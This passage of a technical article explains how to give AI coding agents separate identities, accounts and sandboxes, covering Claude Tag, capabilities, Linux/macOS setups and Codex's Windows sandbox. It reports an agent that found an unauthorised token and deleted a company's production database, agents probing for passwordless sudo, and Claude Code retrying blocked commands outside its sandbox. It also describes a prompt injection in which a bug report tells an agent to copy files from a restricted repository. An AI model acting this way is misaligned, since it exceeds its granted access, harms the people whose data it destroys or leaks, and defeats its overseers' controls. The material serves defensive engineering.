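Requiring both permissions has two drawbacks. First, it blocks some programs that are useful because they have more access than the people who use them. For instance, an agent might tell any employee how many people work in each department by counting records that most employees may not read. To allow this, an administrator would have to make a deliberate exception and check that the answers reveal no more than they should. Second, the system that makes the decision has to know both identities. A code-hosting site can arrange that, but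 the basic file check on Alice's laptop cannot take into account a second person on whose behalf a process is running.

### Claude in a shared channel

Claude Tag, which puts Anthropic's AI model Claude into the workplace chat program Slack, uses different identities in different kinds of conversation. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (Noah Zweben, Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons for not acting as the user in shared channels. Agents increasingly schedule their own tasks and respond to events after the person who asked has logged off, and in a channel with several people, no single person's permissions are the right ones to apply.

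In a channel, Claude has its own account in each system it uses. It posts as the Claude app, opens change requests as the Claude GitHub App and queries the company's data through a service account that an administrator set up. Administrators choose a basic set of connections for the whole workspace and can change it for individual channels. Each private channel has a separate identity, while public channels share one. The legal department's Claude can't read code unless someone grants it that access. Revoking an identity ends Claude's access everywhere it was used.

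When someone sends Claude a direct message, it uses that person's connected accounts, and the result appears under their name. Anthropic recommends direct messages for work such as drafting email, or for software that only one person has a licence to use.

Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member like Bob can ask Claude to read a repository he has no access to himself, provided the channel's profile includes it. Zweben calls this "unusual" but considers it a necessary step. Administrators can limit a channel's profile to what its least-privileged member may see. In a channel with Alice and Bob, the agent could then use only repositories 3 and 4, so Alice could not use it for 5 and 6 there. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also decide who may use Claude at all.

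Public channels make the problem worse. Tenable, a security company, points out that Anthropic warns in its documentation that anyone who joins a public channel gets the access attached to it. In most Slack workspaces any employee can join a public channel, so whoever sets the rules for joining also decides, perhaps without realizing it, who can read the code.

Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* agrees that Claude should have its own identity but objects to how that identity works. Claude's accounts remain valid between tasks, so someone could misuse their permissions even when Claude has no task. Curity would issue access for each task and let it expire when the task ends. It also objects that a service receiving a request from a channel can identify Claude but not the person who asked, so the service can't refuse Bob while allowing Alice. Curity prefers that the company's own identity system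 check both Claude and the person on every request.

Curity sells software that does this, so it has an interest in finding the gap. But Anthropic plans something close to both remedies. It intends to let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access, and to add a check so that Claude acts only when both the channel's profile and the requesting user's permissions allow it. With that check, Bob could no longer use Claude to open repositories 5 and 6.

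Bob might still learn what is in repositories he can't access. If Alice asks about repository 5 in a channel that Bob reads, both permission checks succeed and he sees the answer. The checks don't cover everyone who can read the reply, so a team that keeps secrets from some of its members would still need a smaller channel or a private reply. Scheduled tasks are awkward too, because the company has to decide whose permissions to check when nobody is asking.

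Anthropic gives mixed advice on how much access to grant. Zweben writes that the teams that benefit most give Claude generous access from the start and reduce it later. In the same post, Zweben advises administrators to begin with a baseline in a few channels, read the audit trail and extend access "one deliberate grant at a time". Only the second approach follows the principle of least privilege.

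The rule separating channels from direct messages may also have changed since June. *Claude Tag*, a page on a personal notes site, reports that since September 2026 a person's own connections also work for requests they make in a channel. If so, Claude could use its own accounts and Alice's in the same conversation. Zweben's assurance that a shared channel can never become "a side door into someone's private documents" depended on the channel having no personal credentials, so it would need a different basis.

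### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

People who agree that agents should have their own identities disagree about whether existing kinds of identity are enough. Companies already give running programs workload identities, which a system issues based on evidence of where and how a program runs, usually as short-lived credentials. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) argues that an agent is a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools, so it needs an identifier and credentials like any other workload. The paper adds that if an agent acts for a user, the user has to delegate authority to it, and the systems it contacts should consider the user when deciding what to allow.

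Their proposal, written by employees of AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, defines no new protocol. According to the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, a working group has adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo says the industry has "an assembly gap", not a standards gap. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already accept workload identities in place of permanent API keys, but he also lists some missing pieces, including a good way for a person to approve an action during a task.

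In *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026), Auth0, which sells identity services, argues that a service account is safe partly because the code that uses it is fixed and an auditor can read it. An agent's behavior, Auth0 says, depends on how a model interprets text, some of it from strangers, so its credential has to impose the limits that fixed code would. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also considers an agent riskier than a service account, because an agent chooses its actions based on inputs its developer never saw and can delegate to other agents.

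Auth0's main example is an incident in April 2026, when an agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and attached backups of PocketOS, a car-rental software company. The agent, running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential failed. It found another token with enough permissions and used that. The agent had explicit safety rules, so the incident supports Auth0's view that written instructions don't reliably restrain agents. It's weaker evidence for giving agents a new kind of identity, because the agent could have done the same damage under any identity as long as it could find and use that token.

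The two positions are closer than they appear. Auth0 wants each agent to have a directory entry, its own limited permissions, a record of whom it acts for and a separate audit trail. All of this is compatible with workload identity, and Auth0 itself proposes extending existing systems instead of building new ones. The risks that both sides list are mainly reasons for narrower permissions and more frequent checks, and they don't show that an agent needs a different kind of identifier.

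Deciding what the name refers to is harder. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a workload identity distinguishes one running instance of a program from another, and thousands of instances of the same agent may run at once. In *What a first-class agent identity actually is*, DataRobot, another vendor, says the workload's identity can serve as the agent's only when each agent corresponds to exactly one workload, an authoritative register lists the agents, and the identity survives restarts. DataRobot would otherwise add an agent identity above the workload identity.

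Alice's coding agent fails at least one condition. It may start several helper agents inside the same process to search different parts of the code, and the operating system would then identify them all as one workload. Restarts are less of a problem, because a workload can keep its name while its credentials change every few minutes. Her employer could give the agent a lasting name and issue a new credential at each start. If the employer also wanted to tell the helpers apart, the harness would have to record which one did what, and outsiders would have to trust the harness.

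AWS's agent service uses two layers of identity. An ordinary role gives the running process access to AWS. A separate directory entry identifies the agent and lets it obtain tokens for particular users. For a single, stable agent with one job, such as Alice's nightly library updater, the second layer would probably add little. It becomes more useful when a company has many short-lived agents and needs to know which of them belong together and who is responsible for them.

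### Permission without identity

Some security researchers think a program's identity shouldn't determine what the system lets it do. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) defend the ticket-like capabilities that Hardy had preferred. In the version they favor, called object capabilities, a program can use only the references it has received, and can pass them on only to programs it already has a reference to.

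They have two complaints about access control lists that bear on agents. The first is that lists need a fairly stable set of names, so in practice they name user accounts, which usually only an administrator can create. A user therefore can't easily start a program with just the part of her authority it needs. The temporary accounts that systemd later introduced reduce this difficulty but don't remove it. The second complaint is about ambient authority, which a program exercises without choosing which of its permissions to use, as Hardy's compiler did when it overwrote the billing records.

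*ACLs Don't* (Close, 2009) goes further, arguing that access control lists can't make correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because information about who contributed what disappears as a message passes from one to the next. Close applies this to attacks on web browsers, in which a malicious page can make a visitor's browser send a request to the visitor's bank. The browser attaches the cookie that proves the visitor is logged in, so the bank recognizes its customer and can't tell that another site wrote the request.

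The same problem can occur under the intersection rule. Suppose Bob, instead of asking the agent for repository 6, hides an instruction in a bug report in repository 3, telling the agent to copy a certain file from repository 6 into its reply. Alice then asks the agent to deal with the report. Alice and the agent may both open repository 6, so both checks succeed. The rule would block a request from Bob himself, but it doesn't check his access when he is the author of something the agent reads.

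With capabilities, Alice would start the agent with only a reference to repository 3. Bob's text could still mention repository 6, but the agent couldn't open it with just the name. The agent wouldn't need an account, and Alice could still cut off its access. Miller and colleagues describe a way to take a capability back, which is commonly believed to be impossible. Alice would give the agent a reference to a small forwarding program that passes requests on to the repository, and keep a separate control for herself. When she used the control, the forwarder would drop its connection to the repository, and the agent's reference would stop working.

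This is a strong argument for giving an agent less authority, but it is less complete for agents than for ordinary programs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) states that under strict object capabilities the confused deputy "cannot arise". That holds if Bob's text can't bring any authority with it and the agent has no other authority to misapply. But if Alice's task requires repositories 3 and 6, the agent has references to both, and Bob's text can still influence which one it uses. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can become a confused deputy if it tries every key it has until one fits. A language model that chooses among its tools after reading a stranger's comment carries a similar risk.

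In practice, Alice may not know at the start which repositories the job will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also points out that a reference to something as broad as "the email service" would grant far too much access. None of the agent frameworks the paper reviewed enforces the discipline from the user to the last agent in a chain, and the paper describes combining it with tasks given in ordinary language as unexplored.

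Like Saltzer and Schroeder's tickets, capabilities also don't settle who is responsible. Alice's employer will want to know which agent changed the code and for whom, which is a good reason to keep an identity for the agent even if that identity doesn't determine what it may open. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that the agent prove its own workload identity and also carry a delegation that names the user, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, a spending limit and an expiry time. Alice's agent could then appear under the same name in every log but have access to repository 3 only until the bug was fixed.

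## Creating a separate account on Linux and macOS

Alice can give her coding agent its own identity on her laptop by creating a second user account, much as she would for a colleague who shared the machine. Several developers have published instructions for this. In *My Claude Code Setup* (Illuminated Computing, 2026), Jungwirth describes running Claude Code on Debian Linux under a separate account, with settings similar to those of Jungwirth's own account but none of its secrets.

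### Setting up the account on Linux

In these commands, the new account is `agent` and the group it shares with Alice is `project`. The word `sudo` runs a command as the administrator, or as another account if `-u` names one. Alice starts by creating the group and the account, then adds herself and the agent to the group:

```
sudo groupadd project
sudo useradd --create-home --user-group --shell /bin/bash agent
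sudo usermod --append --groups project agent
sudo usermod --append --groups project alice
```

Alice has to log out and back in before her membership takes effect. The new account has no password, so nobody can log in to it with one.

Next she closes her own home directory:

```
chmod 0700 /home/alice
```

The last three digits set the permissions of the owner, the group and everyone else, where 7 means full access and 0 means none. To open a file, a process needs permission to pass through every directory above it. Closing the home directory to other accounts therefore protects everything inside, including files whose own permissions would let those accounts read them.

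The project now needs a place outside her home:

```
sudo mkdir -p /srv/work
sudo chown alice:project /srv/work
sudo chmod 2770 /srv/work
sudo setfacl --modify default:group:project:rwx /srv/work
```

The 770 gives Alice and the group full access, and the 2 in front sets the setgid bit. According to the GNU documentation, new files in a directory with this bit inherit the directory's group, and new subdirectories also inherit the bit. Without the bit, a file the agent created would normally belong to the agent's private group, and Alice might be unable to edit it.

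The last command adds a default ACL, a template for the permissions of new files and subdirectories. Without it, new files can often be changed only by their owner, because a setting called the umask withholds permissions from them. A default ACL replaces the umask, according to *acl(5)*, the Linux manual page on access control lists. Alice should copy her project into the directory after this step so that the template applies to its files.

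The template can still fail, because a program may request narrower permissions for a file it creates. Orlitzky demonstrates this with `cp`, the standard copying command. If the original is read-only for its group, `cp` requests read-only group access for the copy, which limits what the ACL can grant. The other account can then read the copy but not change it, unless the copy's owner runs `chmod g+w` on it.

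Alice also needs a way to start programs as the agent. She adds one line to the rules for `sudo`, using the editor `visudo`, which checks the syntax before saving:

```
alice ALL=(agent) NOPASSWD: ALL
```

This lets Alice run any command as `agent` without a password. The agent has no such rule, so it can't use `sudo` to act as Alice or root. Alice types `sudo -u agent -i` to open a shell with the agent's home directory and settings, and starts the harness there. Git, the test runner and everything else the harness launches then run under the agent's UID.

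Finally, the agent gets its own SSH key and, if the project uses the database PostgreSQL, its own database role:

```
sudo -u agent -i ssh-keygen -t ed25519
sudo -u postgres createuser agent
sudo -u postgres createdb --owner=agent shop_test
```

Alice can cancel this key without affecting her own. A role is an account within PostgreSQL, and this one has no administrator rights. Jungwirth gives Claude separate roles and databases for development and testing, so a test that wipes its tables doesn't affect anyone else's data.

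The procedure on a Mac is similar. In *Claude Daemon*, Chang creates a standard user in System Settings and shares each project through two ACL entries, one for the agent and one for the human, that new files inherit. Chang first tried group permissions with a umask, but Claude Code's file-writing tool ignored the umask in the version Chang tested.

### What the published setups share

*A⁴U²*, short for "AI Agent As Another Unix User", is a Linux tool that automates most of these steps and prints each command before running it. It replaces the `sudo` rule with a launcher program that has root's rights only until it switches to the agent's account. The launcher is in the agent's home directory, where a hijacked agent could replace it with another program and wait for Alice to run that instead. The tool therefore checks the launcher's fingerprint against a stored one before each use.

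McCanna's guide, *Keeping secrets from Claude Code*, protects individual files instead of the whole home directory. It creates the agent's account and sets each .env file to mode 600, which lets only the owner read the file. Alice would have to remember to do this for every file that holds a secret. The guide also suggests mode 640 "for extra certainty", but that mode is looser because it also lets the file's group read the file. On a Mac, that group is often `staff`, which normally includes every user created in System Settings and so could include the agent.

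The chief executive of the software company ApostropheCMS wanted an agent that could keep working while a laptop was closed. The company's *How to be more productive with Claude Code, part 1* describes a home media server with two accounts, `human` and `ai`, which share one workspace through a group.

| Setup | What the agent can reach of the user's | How they share code | Who uploads it |
|---|---|---|---|
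| Jungwirth | Nothing in the home directory | Separate copies of the repository | The human, from the agent's account |
| *A⁴U²* | Folders the user adds, read-only or writable | One folder | The user decides |
| McCanna | Whatever other accounts can read, except locked secrets | One folder, if the user allows it | The user decides |
| ApostropheCMS | The shared workspace | One folder | The human, from the human's account |
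| Chang | Folders the user adds, and anything already open to other accounts | One folder | The human, or the agent with its own GitHub account |

If Alice follows Jungwirth or ApostropheCMS, the agent edits the code and she reads the changes, uploads them and opens the change request. The code-hosting site still records only Alice. Jungwirth's agent has its own SSH key, but GitHub treats the key as Jungwirth's because Jungwirth registered it under a personal profile. Jungwirth also protected the key with a passphrase that the agent doesn't know.

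Sharing one folder is more convenient than keeping two copies, but it gives the agent a way to run code as Alice. A Git repository can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically, for example before each commit. If the agent can write to the hooks in a shared repository, it can add one that runs under Alice's UID the next time she commits. The same applies to any build script or tool that the agent can edit and Alice later runs. *A⁴U²* counts it as a security advantage that the agent must install its own copies of Alice's tools.

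Separate copies keep the agent's hooks out of Alice's copy, because Git doesn't transfer hooks with commits. Jungwirth connects the two copies over SSH, from the agent's account to the human's. The opposite direction seems safer, since the agent then never needs a login to Alice's account. Alice would add her public key to the agent's account and run `git fetch ssh://agent@localhost/~/src/shop` from her own copy. She should still run the agent's code only in the agent's account until she has reviewed it.

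### How an account differs from a sandbox

The sandboxes built into coding agents use other features of the operating system. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, which is part of the system. On Linux, both now use bubblewrap, a program that starts a process with a restricted view of the files and the network. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) describes Codex's earlier Linux sandbox, which combined the kernel features Landlock, which limits the files a process can open, and seccomp, which blocks selected requests to the kernel, in this case requests to use the network.

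An account gives the agent a lasting name, ownership of the files it creates and its own default settings, whereas a sandbox only restricts what a process may do. With a separate account, Alice can make rules that apply only to the agent, and she can run `sudo pkill -u agent` to stop everything it has left running in the background. *A⁴U²* shows how to limit the account to 16 gigabytes of memory and 1.5 processor cores, and how to send its web traffic through a filter. The filter uses `iptables`, which handles only IPv4, so IPv6 needs matching rules.

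An account also covers more of the agent's software than some sandboxes do. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and restricts only shell commands. The built-in file tools follow Claude Code's own permission rules, while hooks and local MCP servers (programs that supply extra tools) run with the user's full access. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead. It may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, in some modes without asking. Under a separate account, the shell commands, file tools, hooks and local MCP servers all run as `agent` and can't open Alice's home directory. By contrast, OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes Codex's sandbox as on by default and inherited by Git, package managers and test runners.

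But a separate account can't protect the agent's own secrets from the programs the agent runs. A malicious test script running as `agent` can read the agent's SSH key as easily as the harness can. The script can also contact any server on the internet. Claude Code's sandbox can hide the key from shell commands, limit them to approved internet domains and block them from changing Git hooks in the working directory.

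Alice should use both a separate account and a sandbox if the agent works unattended or has its own credentials. Anthropic recommends that anyone who turns off Claude Code's approval prompts run it in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which sandboxes the whole program. Anthropic's list doesn't include a separate account, though Jungwirth, ApostropheCMS and Chang rely on one when the prompts are off. Alice could run the sandbox runtime inside the agent's account. SandVault, a Mac tool described in GitPedia's *Sandvault* (2025), combines a limited user account with Apple's sandbox.

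For a short job that Alice watches, a sandbox that hides her secrets may be enough, and it takes less work. McCanna added a note to the guide saying that bubblewrap is a far better approach than a separate account because it is faster and more flexible.

Some rules depend on context that neither method checks. The University of Southern California's computing center (USC CARC) lets researchers run agents under their own accounts on its shared clusters. Its *AI Coding Agents* describes a program that checks each shell and file action before it runs and logs the decision. The program blocks destructive commands aimed at another research group's data, even if Unix permissions would allow them. A researcher can install a separate copy of Codex that avoids some of these rules, so the center says a firm boundary also needs controls on the network and credentials.

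### Privacy permissions on a Mac

macOS has a second set of permissions, which it grants to applications instead of accounts. They cover the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, cloud storage and removable disks, among other places. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026), from a blog about Macs, explains how this works for command-line programs, which can't show a permission dialog of their own. macOS traces each one back to the app responsible for it, which is usually Terminal if the user started the program there. If Alice has given Terminal the permission called Full Disk Access, every command-line program she runs in it has that access too, including her coding agent. Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process* gives a similar example, in which a developer starts a calendar app from the terminal program iTerm and macOS asks whether iTerm may see the calendar.

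A separate account remains useful because Full Disk Access doesn't override ordinary file permissions or ACLs (The Eclectic Light Company, *Permissions, privacy and TCC*, 2025). If Alice has blocked other users from her home directory, an agent running under another UID can't open it, even if Terminal has Full Disk Access.

The two systems can also block an agent that should have access. In *Claude Daemon 2*, Chang (2025) spent hours on obscure errors when Claude Code tried to use folders such as Documents, because the terminal app needed Full Disk Access. Alice can avoid this by keeping the shared project outside the protected folders. She also shouldn't rely on privacy permissions to prevent damage, because in The Eclectic Light Company's tests on macOS 26.4, these permissions restricted reading from protected folders but not writing to them.

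Chang found another leak between the accounts. On a Mac, `sudo` changes the UID but leaves the program in the human's login session. A browser crashed when the agent tried to start it there, and the agent's screenshots captured Chang's screen. So an agent with its own account might still see whatever Alice has open, if her terminal has permission to record the screen. Chang solved this by logging in to the agent's account separately, leaving a small server running there and connecting to it from the human's terminal.

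Apple is still changing these protections. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that macOS 27 blocks Terminal from Firefox's profile folder but not from the folder of MacPass, a password manager. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *TCC*, an app can sometimes read a protected folder even when the settings page shows that it has no access. Alice should therefore test a folder by trying to list its contents from the agent's shell, started the way she normally starts it.

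### Checking the separation

One group membership or `sudo` rule can undo this separation, so the administrator should test the account after creating it and after any major change to the machine. These checks are for Linux. Alice runs the `sudo` check from her own account and the others in the agent's shell.

| Possible failure | Check | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Other accounts can read Alice's files | `ls /home/alice` | "Permission denied" |
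| Secrets are readable elsewhere on the disk | `find / -name '.env*' -readable 2>/dev/null` | Only the agent's own files |
| The agent has copies of Alice's environment variables | `env` | None of her tokens or passwords |
| The agent is in a powerful group | `id -nG` | No `docker`, `sudo`, `wheel` or `admin` |
| A `sudo` rule is too broad | `sudo -l -U agent` | The agent may not run `sudo` |
| The agent can use another program's socket | `find /run /tmp -type s -writable 2>/dev/null` | Only standard system sockets and its own |
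| Several agents share the account | `ps -u agent -o pid,args` | Programs from one agent |
| The kernel has a known flaw | `uname -r` | A version with the distribution's latest security fixes |

Blocking the agent from Alice's home directory doesn't protect copies of her secrets on a backup disk, in a temporary folder or in the shared project. Mode 600 stops the agent from reading her .env file in the project, but the agent can still delete or replace the file if it can write to the project folder. It's better to keep her secrets out of that folder and give the agent its own file with test credentials.

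By default, `sudo` discards most of the caller's environment variables, but `-E` keeps them. *Running Claude Code as yourself* uses `-E` to give the agent the same working environment as its user, and warns readers not to keep API tokens in environment variables. *A⁴U²* passes on only the language and terminal settings, plus any variables that the user names. This is safer because Alice doesn't have to remember what is in her environment.

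Developers use the `docker` group to run containers without typing a password, but Docker's background service runs as root, and Docker warns that the group gives its members root-level privileges. An agent in the group could start a container with access to the whole disk, including Alice's home directory. Jungwirth refused to add Claude to the group and calls containers the biggest annoyance of the arrangement. Jungwirth is considering either a version of Docker that runs without root or a separate computer for the agent.

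Agents do look for administrator rights. *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* describes an agent that tried on numerous occasions to find out whether it could use `sudo` without a password. Allowing a single command through `sudo` can also grant more than the administrator intended. Jungwirth half-admits to exploiting, at a first job, a rule that allowed editing one configuration file. The text editor vim can start other programs, which run with the editor's administrator rights.

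A Unix socket is a file through which programs on the same computer exchange messages. Its permissions determine who can connect. Chang's server for the agent's login session uses a socket that every account on the Mac can open, and anyone who connects can run commands as the agent. This may not matter on a laptop with one human user, but on a shared machine the socket should be in a directory that only Alice and the agent can enter. Alice's SSH key helper also has a socket, which the agent's account and group should not be able to access.

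Agents should not share an account, for the same reason that services stopped sharing "nobody". *A⁴U²* can create a further account with one command.

Kernel flaws are harder to deal with, because the kernel enforces all the other limits. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes GhostLock, a flaw found by an AI system that let researchers turn an ordinary account into root in about five seconds, with a 97% success rate. Alice is protected from such a flaw only once an update exists and she has restarted into the new kernel. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports six newly public Linux flaws, one of which had a working root exploit but no merged fix.

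Jungwirth worries that a future model might look for such flaws on its own initiative, and now installs updates by hand more often. Adding a sandbox doesn't necessarily help, because the sandbox relies on the same kernel. SC Media's *‘Bad Epoll’ vulnerability allows root access on Linux and Android* (2026) describes an exploit that gained root from inside Chrome's sandbox.

Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine, which has its own kernel, the strongest form of separation. Jungwirth isn't sure it would be safer in practice. Virtual machines have also had flaws that let programs escape to the host, and some share a folder with it. Vagrant, a tool for managing virtual machines, shares the folder that contains its own configuration file, so a hijacked agent could alter the file and wait for Alice to run Vagrant again.

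## Creating a separate account on Windows

Alice could create a second account on a Windows laptop by hand, but OpenAI and Microsoft have built software that does it for her. OpenAI's software creates accounts for the company's coding agent, Codex, while Microsoft has added agent accounts to Windows itself. OpenAI mainly wanted to limit what the agent's commands could change and where they could connect. Microsoft also wanted to let people distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

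### The Windows tools OpenAI rejected

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users could either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or let the agent run everything without restrictions. The team considered three candidates for a Windows equivalent of the sandboxing features it used on macOS and Linux.

The first was AppContainer, the Windows sandbox for apps. It works well when an app's developer knows in advance exactly what the app needs. Codex runs command shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs the model chooses, so its developers couldn't specify everything it would need.

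Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine with a fresh desktop, and Windows deletes everything in it when the user closes it. It isolates programs more strongly than AppContainer and runs almost any software. But Codex needs to work directly with Alice's project, compiler and settings, which would be outside the sandbox. The Home edition of Windows also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

The third candidate was Mandatory Integrity Control, which labels processes and files as low, medium or high integrity. A process can't write to a file with a higher label than its own, even if the file's ACL would allow it. Codex could have run its commands at low integrity and relabeled the project folder as low. Wiesen objected that the new label would also open the folder to low-integrity processes unrelated to Codex.

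### Two checks on every write

OpenAI's first working version ran commands under the user's own account and needed no administrator rights. It used a synthetic SID, an identifier that belongs to no real user but can still appear in an ACL. The service SIDs in Windows Vista were similar.

The other component was a write-restricted process token. It contains a second list of SIDs besides the user's own, and a write succeeds only if it passes two checks:

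1. The user must have permission to write to the file.
2. At least one SID on the second list must also have permission.

Reads need only the user's permission, so this kind of token doesn't hide any files.

Codex created a synthetic SID called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to write, execute and delete in the project folder, plus any other folders the user had named in Codex's settings. It then ran each command under a token whose second list contained `sandbox-write`, the SID of the current login session and Everyone, a built-in group that covers practically every account. If Alice had used this version, the checks would have worked out like this:

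| What a command tries to change | May Alice write there? | May a SID on the second list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source file in the project | Yes | Yes, `sandbox-write` | Allowed |
| The project's `.git` folder | Yes | No, Codex denies it | Blocked |
| Alice's SSH settings | Yes | No | Blocked |
| A Windows system file | No | No | Blocked |
| A folder that Everyone may write to | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Allowed |

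Codex blocks writes to `.git` and to two folders of agent settings, `.codex` and `.agents`, even though all three are inside the project. This stops a sandboxed command from adding a Git hook that would later run as Alice. It also stops the command from committing its work, because Git stores commits in `.git`.

The last row is a weakness. OpenAI's *Windows*, the documentation for Codex on that system, explains that Codex may warn about folders that the Everyone group can write to, because the sandbox can't fully protect them. It advises removing that permission where possible.

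Relying on ACLs also made the sandbox slow to set up and awkward to change, because on Windows Codex may have to edit the permissions of a large folder. On macOS, it can generate a new set of rules whenever it needs one.

### Why the firewall needed a separate account

The first version had no reliable way to block the network, because adding rules to Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights. OpenAI instead changed the environment variables that many programs consult before connecting. The new values sent web traffic to a dead address on the same computer and replaced Git's SSH command with one that failed immediately. Codex also placed fake copies of the programs `ssh` and `scp` where Windows would find them before the real ones.

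These measures did not stop programs that ignored the variables and opened connections directly. A malicious test script could do this, and so could a harmless program with its own networking code. Wiesen considered this too risky and gave up on avoiding administrator rights.

Administrator rights weren't enough, because the firewall also had to recognize which processes to block. Windows Firewall can't match a SID on the second list, so a rule couldn't target processes with `sandbox-write` in their tokens. It could match the account a process ran under, but that was Alice's account, and a rule for her account was too broad. Rules for individual programs were also too broad, and a rule for one network port would leave the others open.

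OpenAI therefore had Codex create two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from CodexSandboxOffline, and CodexSandboxOnline has no such rule. Commands still run under a write-restricted token with the same three kinds of SID on its second list, but the token now belongs to one of these accounts instead of to Alice.

OpenAI calls this the elevated sandbox, because setting it up requires administrator rights. It keeps the first version, the unelevated sandbox, as a fallback. A user can select the stronger one in Codex's configuration file:

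```toml
[windows]
sandbox = "elevated"
```

### Setting up the accounts and starting a command

A separate setup program does the work that needs administrator rights, so Codex can run without them. The program creates the synthetic SID and the two accounts if they don't exist yet, and adds or checks the firewall rules. It encrypts the accounts' passwords with Windows' built-in Data Protection API and saves them where the sandbox accounts can't read them. Codex needs the passwords later to log in as one of these accounts and start a command.

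The setup program also has to restore access that the first version had automatically. By default, a Windows user can't read another user's profile folder, which contains their documents and settings, so many ordinary commands would fail under a new account. OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read whatever the user could, so the program gives the new accounts permission to read Alice's profile folder, the Windows folder, both Program Files folders and ProgramData, where programs keep shared data.

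Changing these permissions can take a long time, so the program does it in the background. The list is incomplete, so a command may still fail because it can't read some other folder. Alice can then make that folder readable for the rest of the session by typing `/sandbox-add-read-dir` followed by the folder's full path.

Starting a command was harder than creating the accounts. Wiesen first planned for Codex, running as Alice, to log in as the sandbox user, restrict the resulting process token and start the command with it. The last step failed because Windows normally lets only highly privileged programs start a process with another user's token, although a program may use a restricted copy of its own token.

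OpenAI solved this with a small extra program called the command runner. When Alice's agent wants to run her tests, the following happens:

1. Codex, running as Alice, uses the stored password to start the command runner under a sandbox account.
2. The runner looks up the SID of its own login session and makes a write-restricted copy of its own token.
3. The runner starts the tests with the restricted token, and every program they launch inherits the restrictions.

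By default, Codex also runs commands on a private desktop, which keeps any windows they open separate from those on Alice's screen.

### What the Codex accounts don't cover

The two accounts protect Alice's privacy much less than the Linux accounts in the published guides. The Linux accounts couldn't open her home directory, whereas Codex deliberately makes most of her Windows profile readable. A hijacked command could read a password file in her profile under either account, but could send it elsewhere only under the online one. The decision to allow network access therefore matters more on Windows than it might appear to.

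The sandbox accounts are ordinary principals, so Alice can reduce this risk by adding a deny entry for them to the ACL of her `.ssh` folder, without affecting her own access. Windows gives such an entry priority over permissions that the folder inherits from her profile. She couldn't have done this in the first version because every read used her own identity. She should test the rule with a sandboxed command. The rule wouldn't restrict Codex itself, which still runs as Alice.

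The accounts also don't identify a particular agent or task. Their names show only whether a command had network access. The Codex app can run several agents in parallel, and setup reuses the accounts if they already exist. If two agents were working on Alice's laptop and one deleted a file, a log listing only account names might show CodexSandboxOffline for both agents' actions. An investigator could distinguish the deletion from Alice's own actions, but would need Codex's records to learn which agent deleted the file.

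On a company laptop, Alice's employer may block the new local accounts or firewall changes that setup requires. Even if setup succeeds, commands can fail with Windows error 1385, which means that company policy denies the sandbox accounts the type of login they need. If Codex can't finish the stronger setup, it can switch to the unelevated sandbox, where commands run under Alice's own account and network blocking is weak. OpenAI considers this a useful stopgap and recommends asking the IT department to permit the full setup.

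### Microsoft's agent accounts

Microsoft announced its own approach in October 2025, in Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The company set out four principles for agents that use the new features:

- Each agent has an account distinct from the user's, so Windows can apply different rules to it.
- The agent starts with few permissions, and the user can grant more or take them back.
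- A trusted source must sign the agent's software, so Windows can block a harmful agent.
- The agent collects and processes personal data only for clearly defined purposes.

Microsoft compares sharing files with an agent to sharing them with a relative or colleague who has an account on the same computer. The agent has a standard account, without administrator rights.

The first agent to use these accounts was Copilot Actions, which operates ordinary applications by clicking and typing. Microsoft began offering it in November 2025 to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows (Microsoft, 2025). Programs the agent opens run under its account, in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace.

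In the preview, the workspace is a separate Windows session. Windows normally gives each person who logs in a session with its own desktop and open windows. The agent can work in a spreadsheet while Alice uses her own desktop, and it has only limited access to what she is doing there. Chang had to set up something similar by hand on a Mac after the agent's screenshots captured the wrong screen.

According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for all users of the computer.

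An agent account can reach very little of the user's profile apart from six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, agents could request access to these folders whenever the feature was on, and users could limit that access only by turning the feature off. In December 2025, Microsoft described newer preview versions with separate settings for each agent. The user can choose whether Windows always allows access to the six folders, never allows it, or asks every time, which is the default.

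Codex can read most of Alice's profile but write only to her project. Copilot Actions, by contrast, can't normally open her `.ssh` folder or browser profile, but once she consents, it can read and change everything in Documents. The three options apply to the six folders together, so she can't share Downloads while keeping her tax records in Documents private.

The agent can also use any folder that is open to all users, and any application installed for all of them. By default, Windows lets every logged-in user change files in a new folder at the top of the C: drive, so the agent could work on Alice's project in `C:\work` without access to her profile. She shouldn't keep passwords there, because the agent could read them.

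Windows also runs some MCP servers under an agent account and keeps a register of them. A server in an agent session can't directly reach Alice's files, settings, stored credentials or open windows. But it can use the internet, so a hijacked server could send out any file she had given it access to.

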